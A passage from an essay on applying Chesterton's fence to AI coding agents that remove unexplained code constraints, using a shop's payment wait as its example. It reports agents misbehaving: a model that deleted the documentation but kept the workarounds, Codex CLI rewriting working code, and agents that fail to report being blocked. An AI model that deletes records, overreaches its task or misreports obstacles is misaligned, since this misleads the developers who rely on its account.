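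*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of twelve models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%. That gain was 44% of what it would have been if the programs had failed independently. The share was below 30% when all the programs came from the same model.

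Using models from different companies may not help much either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models, now out of date, on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

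*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) warns that such results depend on what they are compared with, since models may fail together just because some questions are hard. The cause matters for explaining shared failures, but a team that wants a second opinion has the same problem whether the agents share a blind spot or the reason for a rule is hard to find.

Shared mistakes can also concentrate harm. Suppose 1,000 shops have agents tidy their payment programs, and each shop has a 1% chance of losing a needed safeguard. If the mistakes are independent, about ten shops will lose one. If they are fully shared, there is a 99% chance that no shop does and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do, perhaps in the same week. The average is ten in both cases, but ten failures are much easier to deal with than 1,000 at once.

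*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes related work by Kleinberg and Raghavan on organizations that share a scoring rule. The rule may look like the best choice to each organization but leave society worse off, because they all make the same mistakes. One advantage of a mistake shared by many agents is that improving the model may correct it everywhere.

### More removals and more constraints

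If each inquiry takes little effort, people will attempt more removals. A programmer who investigates ten constraints a year and finds 90% of the real reasons behind them will, on the model's assumptions, make a bad removal about once in five years. An agent that investigates 1,000 a year with the same accuracy will remove 740, including 20 that were needed. The team gains 220 days of work overall but has a bad removal every two or three weeks. If customers suffer most of the harm, they may be worse off even though there is a net gain overall.

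Making code easier to produce also creates more unexplained constraints. *From Chesterton's fence to Chesterton's gap*, by the owner of an open-source project, describes people sending in 10,000-line pull requests without asking whether anyone wants them. The additions are often well made but unnecessary. The blog *Perhaps worth considering* compares the build-up of such code to what happens in a large organization whose staff change from day to day, but argues that people could never have created the problem as fast as agents can. Instruction files have grown in a similar way.

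This makes any given constraint more likely to be useless, which seems to favour deletion. Suppose people added 100 constraints to a program, 20 of them needed, and agents then added 500, 5 of them needed. Only 4.2% of the 600 are needed, so deleting them all without inquiry would gain the team 75 days. Deleting only those the agents added would gain 395 days, so a record of who added each constraint would be worth 320 days.

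Agents sometimes delete the records they have. In *I can also write lines of code for free*, a Hacker News discussion, a developer describes a 2,500-line screen that a model wrote for an app. About half of it was documentation. The model kept adding workarounds for a memory problem until the file passed 4,000 lines. When the developer asked it to reduce redundancy and size, it removed nearly all the documentation and kept the workarounds, which were then impossible to understand. The developer rewrote the screen in a day and a half and solved the memory problem with two lines of code. This is one person's experience, but an agent that tidies code this way makes later inquiry less accurate.

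### Whether understanding has become cheaper

Willison observes in *Writing code is cheap now* that many engineering habits developed because code took a lot of effort to write. Writing it by hand also gave at least one person some understanding of it. Gross argues in *Code is Cheap(er)* that AI has therefore increased the effort needed to understand code. Nobody understands generated code until somebody reads it, and reading code is harder than writing it, as Spolsky also argued.

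Some people reply that programmers don't understand a compiler's output either. Gross answers that a compiler is deterministic and programmers keep the source code, whereas a model's output can vary and people usually don't keep the prompts.

Gross and Anthropic could both be right, because Anthropic is writing about old code and Gross about the amount of new code. If agents cut the time to understand 1,000 lines by 90%, but a team ends up with 20 times as much code, the total time doubles. *You Need AI That Reduces Maintenance Costs* makes a similar point with an illustrative model. In the model, AI doubles the speed of writing code that is as easy to maintain as before, and the extra maintenance wipes out the productivity gain after 19 months.

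Understanding what code does is also easier than finding out why it is there. IBM argues that the real work of modernizing an application is in how it runs, recovers and connects with everything around it. The reason for the shop's wait, for example, is in the warehouse system. Rosenbaum adds in *Can Claude Code Really Understand COBOL Applications?* that a replacement for an old system needs all of its business rules, so finding most of them isn't enough. IBM and Rosenbaum's company both have a commercial interest in this argument, but it fits the model, in which all the losses come from the few reasons that an inquiry misses.

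Gross recommends that engineers take pride in the code they remove or keep out of a system. Keeping an unnecessary constraint out is easier than removing one later, because whoever proposed it is still there to explain it and nothing depends on it yet.

### Who benefits from a missing reason

A commenter in the Hacker News discussion objects that Chesterton's rule favours systems whose builders don't document what the systems are for, or even hide it. In *Chesterton’s Fence*, Kicks Condor similarly writes that a fence becomes "quite invulnerable" if its purpose is obscure enough. A department that likes its veto over other people's spending might prefer not to say what the veto is for, because others could check a stated reason and find that it no longer applies.

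Most programmers probably leave out reasons because writing them takes time, but a rule against removing unexplained constraints can still make undocumented constraints outlast documented ones, without anyone intending it. Suppose an organization has 100 useful constraints, half of them documented, and each year a tenth of those still useful become useless. It removes documented constraints when they become useless but keeps all the undocumented ones because it can't explain them. After ten years it will have about 17 documented constraints, all useful, and 50 undocumented ones, of which about 33 are useless.

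Removing every unexplained constraint would reverse the incentive by giving people a reason to explain the ones they add, as Google's Beyoncé Rule gives them a reason to test behaviour they want to keep. Another commenter in *I can also write lines of code for free* says that whoever built the fence should have put a sign on it, and recommends tests to check that the original problem doesn't come back. This makes sense for new constraints but works less well for old ones, whose authors may be gone. The shop's programmer, for example, left years ago and can't respond to the incentive.

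If a written reason were enough to protect a constraint, people could also have agents write a plausible reason for every constraint. Suppose this led the team in the first example to accept false reasons for six in ten useless constraints. An inquiry that finds 90% of real reasons would then be worth −0.18 days instead of 0.22, and the team would do better to keep every constraint without inquiring. The incentive to document therefore works only if somebody checks the reasons.

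When agents can inquire accurately, people gain less by hiding the reason for a constraint, because an agent may discover that the constraint is useless even if nobody documented it. But inquiry gives less protection against a department that keeps its reasons out of every record an agent can search.

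## What an agent should do before and after removing a constraint

Some people want an agent to learn a constraint's purpose before removing it, some would rather remove it and watch what happens, and some would leave the decision to the constraint's owner. They can agree on most of a procedure, because all of them are better off if the agent knows what a constraint does before changing it, can reverse the change, and leaves a record for whoever comes next. They disagree about what the agent should do when it searches for a reason and finds none, and about whether it still needs permission when it has found the reason.

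The table applies such a procedure to the shop's two-second wait. If the test shows that the wait still catches late cancellations, the agent keeps it and ends the procedure. The remaining steps cover the case where the shop has replaced its warehouse system and no longer needs the wait.

| Step | In the shop |
|---|---|
| Identify what the constraint prevents | Charging for an order that someone cancels within two seconds of the first reading |
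| Search the history and the records outside the code | The commit message is only "fix checkout", so ask support staff to look for complaints from that month |
| State a reason and test it | The warehouse cancels duplicates late; log every order that changes between the two readings |
| Judge how reversible the removal is | Restoring the line takes a minute, but refunds take longer |
| Ask the owner if the loss could be large | Write to whoever is responsible for payments |
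| Remove one thing at a time | Delete the wait, keep the second reading, and name the wait in the pull request's title |
| Watch for a set period | Set an alert for repeated charges |
| Record what was removed and why | Explain in the commit message what the wait was for and why the shop no longer needs it |

### Before the removal

An agent can usually work out from the code alone, in a few minutes, what a constraint prevents. It should start with what the constraint does now, because the author's intention can mislead, as with the card company's pause. *Chesterton Audit*, a set of instructions for coding agents, adds a practical reason: people who can't describe the behaviour they are about to lose can't restore it later.

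The agent should list the places it searched and the places it couldn't, because "no reason found" means little if it read only the commit messages. The main drawback of a thorough search is that it takes other people's time, since support staff may need ten minutes to find the old complaints.

The agent should state the reason for the constraint in a form that evidence could contradict. "For stability" is too vague to check, but "the warehouse system cancels duplicates about a second late" can be checked against a log. That second reason also implies when the shop can stop waiting. Collecting the log takes several days, which is reasonable for a payment program but excessive for a half-second pause in a test.

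To judge reversibility, the agent needs to estimate how much harm would occur before anyone restored the constraint. At five duplicates a day, the shop would overcharge about 105 customers if it took three weeks to notice. If an alert notified someone within a day of the first repeated charge, it would overcharge about five. The agent can make the removal safer by setting up the alert first. This might take an hour or two, and some alerts will be false alarms about customers who meant to buy two of something.

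When asking the owner, the agent should explain what the wait does, what it is probably for, where the agent searched, what the shop would gain, and how the shop would notice a mistake. Roeckx's question about OpenSSL gave line numbers but no function names, which may have contributed to the bad answer he got. If a constraint exists to limit whoever is doing the work, like the second signature on invoices, the agent should ask even when the likely loss is small.

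### After the removal

The wait and the second reading are separate constraints, and nearly all the delay comes from the wait. If the agent deletes only the wait and charges go wrong, the shop has only one change to investigate. Small changes are also easier to review, because the reviewer has fewer interactions between changes to consider. Eini writes in *Maintainability in the age of coding agents* that the complexity of a review "scales exponentially" with the amount of code changed, though that is probably an exaggeration.

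Removing constraints one at a time can be slow. If a team watches for two weeks after each removal, 40 removals take about a year and a half. The team can overlap removals in unrelated parts of the program and remove constraints one at a time only where two might cover the same need.

The less often the harm would occur, the longer the agent should watch for it. If it would happen r times a day on average, the chance of seeing none in t days is e^(−rt), which falls to about 5% when t = 3/r. At five duplicates a day, the shop would need to watch for about 14 hours after removing the wait for all orders, or 60 days after removing it for 1% of them. These figures are right only if the alert catches every double charge and duplicates are equally common all year. If most duplicates happen at Christmas, the shop has to keep watching until the season is over.

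An agent won't remember to come back and check, so it should leave an automatic alert and a dated task for a named person.

Software teams already have a format for recording decisions, the architecture decision record. Michael Nygard introduced it in Cognitect's *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011), arguing that a newcomer who doesn't know the reason for a decision can only accept it blindly or change it blindly. Each record is a page or two, kept with the code, and covers the circumstances, the decision, its status, and its consequences, including the bad ones. If the team reverses a decision, it keeps the old record and marks it "superseded". Nygard's evidence was favourable comments from six to ten developers over a few months.

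These records are for large choices, such as which database to use. Stetsenko argues that they miss the far more numerous small ones, such as how a function retries a failed request, and that separate files go out of date. Lore, Stetsenko's alternative, adds labelled lines to the commit message to record details such as rejected options, how reversible the change is, and what nobody tested. A commit message stays attached to the change it describes, but the reason it gives can still stop applying. Stetsenko suggests comparing a team that uses Lore with one that doesn't for six months, but has not reported such a trial.

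### When no reason turns up

If the search finds nothing, no procedure can satisfy all three views, but an agent can decide many cases by the size of the possible loss. It can delete an unexplained pause in a test, since a failure would show up soon and harm no customers. It should keep an unexplained wait just before a card payment, tell the owner, and start a log.

It should also leave a comment beside the wait, such as "Purpose unknown. Searched commits and issue reports, December 2026, but not email or warehouse code. May prevent double charges. Payments lead to decide by March." This takes a minute to write and saves the next agent from repeating the search. Without the deadline, the comment could become another reason to leave the wait in place indefinitely.

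This works only if agents say when they have found nothing. In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) removed every fact that agents needed for a coding task. Claude Opus reported that it was blocked in all eight trials, Claude Sonnet in two, and GPT-5 in Codex CLI in none. The missing facts were values that the code needed, not reasons for constraints, and eight trials is a small number. Still, a team whose agent seldom reports being blocked should ask it to link to evidence for every reason it gives.

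### Changing things in a chemical plant

Chemical plants in the United States must by law follow a procedure like this. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, set out the requirement in its *Final Rule on Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals* (1992), which is meant to prevent chemical accidents or limit their harm. The rule's "management of change" section requires a plant to have written procedures that address, before any change, its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, any new operating instructions, the time it needs, and who must authorize it. The plant must then train the affected workers before restarting and update its documents.

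OSHA's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* requires an engineer to justify a change and assess its effects, which is slightly different from explaining why somebody installed the old equipment. If the original technical information no longer exists, the plant may develop it again while analysing the hazards. A plant therefore has to work out what a valve nobody understands does, but it doesn't have to keep the valve forever, as it would under a literal reading of Chesterton's parable.

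Two limits reduce the work involved. The procedure applies only to dangerous processes, such as those with 10,000 pounds or more of flammable gas, and it exempts a "replacement in kind", one that satisfies the design specification. Refactoring is the nearest equivalent in software. But the exemption can let a harmful change through if the specification is incomplete. If the shop's specification said "read the order twice before charging", a half-second wait would satisfy it and customers would still pay twice.

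Plants often fail to comply when changes look ordinary. ISHN, a trade magazine, reports that common failures involve changes to equipment design and operating procedures, as well as regular maintenance and repair. The Washington Administrative Code's *Management of change* explicitly covers temporary repairs. Similar coverage would be useful in software, where a hurried fix can stay in place for six years.

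Using the whole procedure for every deleted line would be excessive. Answering the five questions about the wait might take an hour, but that is little work compared with refunding five customers a day.

### Instructions that mention Chesterton's fence

Several developers have published skills based on Chesterton's fence. A skill is a set of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. *Agent Skills* (Osmani, 2026) describes a popular collection that applies the principle to simplifying code. Its instructions also include "touch only what you're asked to touch" and a list of common excuses for skipping a step, with replies, because models are good at inventing them. The simplification skill has been installed about 75,000 times, according to skills.sh's *Code Simplification* (2026).

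Nous Research's *Simplify Code*, a skill that comes installed with the company's Hermes agent, tells the agent to look up the commit behind a line before proposing to remove it, and to mark its confidence as low if it can't find the line's purpose. The agent may make safe changes itself, such as deleting unused imports, but must leave risky ones to a person. An agent following these instructions would probably report the shop's wait instead of deleting it. But the skill normally covers only recent edits, so the agent wouldn't look at a six-year-old line unless someone asked it to.

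*Chesterton Audit* is stricter. It warns that pauses and retries usually guard against a specific failure. It requires an agent that can't find the reason for one to leave the code alone, label it, or find out what the author intended. This rule would protect the wait, but also the pointless database retries that a model added in *Chesterton's Fence is no more*.

*Chesterton's Fence Investigation* sets out six steps, from locating the code to deciding whether to preserve, modify, replace or remove it. Before removing it, the agent needs evidence that the original reason for it no longer applies. None of the four options fits when the agent can't find the reason for a constraint. An agent could follow all six steps and still remove the card company's pause, because searching the code for references wouldn't reveal the late cancellations.

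None of these publishers reports testing whether its instructions change what agents delete, and installation counts don't show that the instructions work. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) cites a study in which prohibitions helped coding agents, but random rules helped as much as carefully chosen ones. Mao and colleagues found that a rule requiring new evidence reduced harmful changes, but in their test, keeping the existing work was always correct.

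### One sentence that stopped the rewrites

Xu and Wu ran the best direct test of a norm. They showed that agents follow outdated instruction files, and they also tried a remedy. In half of their 320 runs, they added one sentence to the user's own instruction file, which applies to all of that user's projects. This sentence instructed the agent to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" if documentation and code disagree, and to report each inconsistency.

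The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%. Codex CLI's rewrites of working code, which had removed a median of 198 lines each, stopped, and every run passed its tests. The agents also used slightly fewer steps, so following the sentence took almost no extra work.

Without the sentence, Claude Code pointed out the disagreement in 79 of 80 runs but still mostly followed the outdated file. This fits Xu and Wu's explanation that models are trained to rank instructions above text returned by tools, so that a command planted in a web page can't take control of an agent. The added sentence is itself an instruction, so an agent that follows the code is now also following instructions. Claude Code emphatically tells the model to obey instruction files, but Codex CLI doesn't and followed the outdated file even more often, so the wording that introduces the files can't be the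 main cause.

The sentence gave the code precedence and also asked for a report, so the experiment can't fully separate the two effects. Claude Code already reported conflicts without being asked, which suggests that precedence mattered more, at least for that agent.

In the shop example, the sentence would help keep an agent from removing the fixed wait to follow an old style-guide rule against such waits. It wouldn't keep the agent from removing the wait when a user asks for a faster checkout, because a request isn't documentation.

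### When the document is right and the code is wrong

In all 40 of Xu and Wu's projects, the document was out of date, so following the code was always correct. Real projects also contain the opposite case, where a written rule is newer than the code that breaks it. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) checked 184 written rules about which parts of a program may use which others, and confirmed that existing code already broke 33 of them (18%) on the day they were written. In 26 of those 33 cases, all the offending code was older than the project's first instruction file.

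Many of these rules seem to be goals. In one project, the team told agents not to use Material UI, a library of buttons and menus, because they were removing it from the code. The code used the library in 132 places when the team wrote the rule and in 74 at the end of the study. An agent that followed the existing code instead of the rule might copy one of the remaining uses and add another.

Ghimire and Damian's checker found only four rules that the code followed at first and broke later. So for this kind of rule, a conflict more often meant that the code had not yet been changed to match the document than that the document was out of date. But they tracked most files for only a couple of months, and more rules would presumably become outdated over several years.

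Mohammadi and colleagues found that agents wrote the better form of code in every decision when a written standard required it, in 33% of decisions when they had only good code to imitate, and in none when the standard required the worse form. An outdated standard was therefore worse than no standard. But on these figures, a team unsure whether a rule is current should keep it if it has better than a one in three chance of being right.

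Ghimire and Damian recommend marking which rules are goals, and stating the current exceptions and the direction of change. A team could combine this with Xu and Wu's sentence, so that the code takes precedence except where a rule is marked as a goal. Nobody has tested that combination. In either case, an agent shouldn't rewrite existing code just to match a document unless someone has asked it to.

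### What people owe when they add a constraint

Most of this investigation would be unnecessary if people explained constraints when they added them. The shop's programmer could have written about 50 words:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reason | The warehouse system cancels duplicate orders about a second late, so customers can pay twice |
| Rejected | A half-second wait, because it is too short |
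| Not tested | Busy periods such as Christmas |
| Owner | Whoever is responsible for payments |
| Review | When the warehouse system changes, or in two years |

Few people give reasons for their instructions, even in files written for agents. Zarzycki examined the instruction files of about 6,000 popular projects and estimates that 74% of instructions in a typical project give no reason, and that only 10.8% of projects cite an incident or other evidence for any instruction. Reasons seem to help agents as well as maintainers. Chakrabarti found that comments explaining instructions kept the files smaller and, in a small test, improved how well agents followed the instructions by 17.7%.

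Suppose a record takes five minutes to write, and records let later inquiries find 90% of the real reasons for constraints instead of 60%. In the earlier example, that improvement was worth 0.22 working days (about an hour and three quarters) per constraint investigated. Writing records would then save more time than it takes if somebody later investigated more than about one constraint in 20.

Agents can make it easier to record assumptions and decisions. *AssumptionMiner* (2026) automatically records the small assumptions a model makes while writing code, because there are too many to write down by hand. In *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (2026), software architects said they let AI draft decision records but insisted on human judgment for the rationale. That seems wise, since a model can invent a convincing reason. Stetsenko also worries that people will approve poor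 records without reading them.

A constraint's owner should be recorded as a role, such as head of payments, because people leave. Adding a person's name is useful while that person still works at the organization.

Someone should review a constraint when something it depends on changes, and also on a set date in case nobody noticed the change. Ghimire and Damian found a similar pattern in descriptions of file locations. When a file moved or disappeared, developers corrected 61% of the outdated descriptions, mostly in the same commit, but the rest had been wrong for a median of 59 days when the study ended. OSHA also uses fixed intervals, requiring a review of each hazard analysis at least every five years and yearly certification that operating procedures are current.

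Reviewing 200 constraints for ten minutes each takes about 33 hours, and a busy team would soon start approving them without looking. Reviewing only the 20 that could do serious harm takes a little over three hours. For rules written for agents, replaying old failures, as Hassanzadeh Aliabadi did, is a low-effort way to choose which ones to review.

If nobody has reviewed the constraint by the review date, it should stay in force and the owner should get a reminder. Otherwise the shop could start charging customers twice because the head of payments was on holiday and missed the review.
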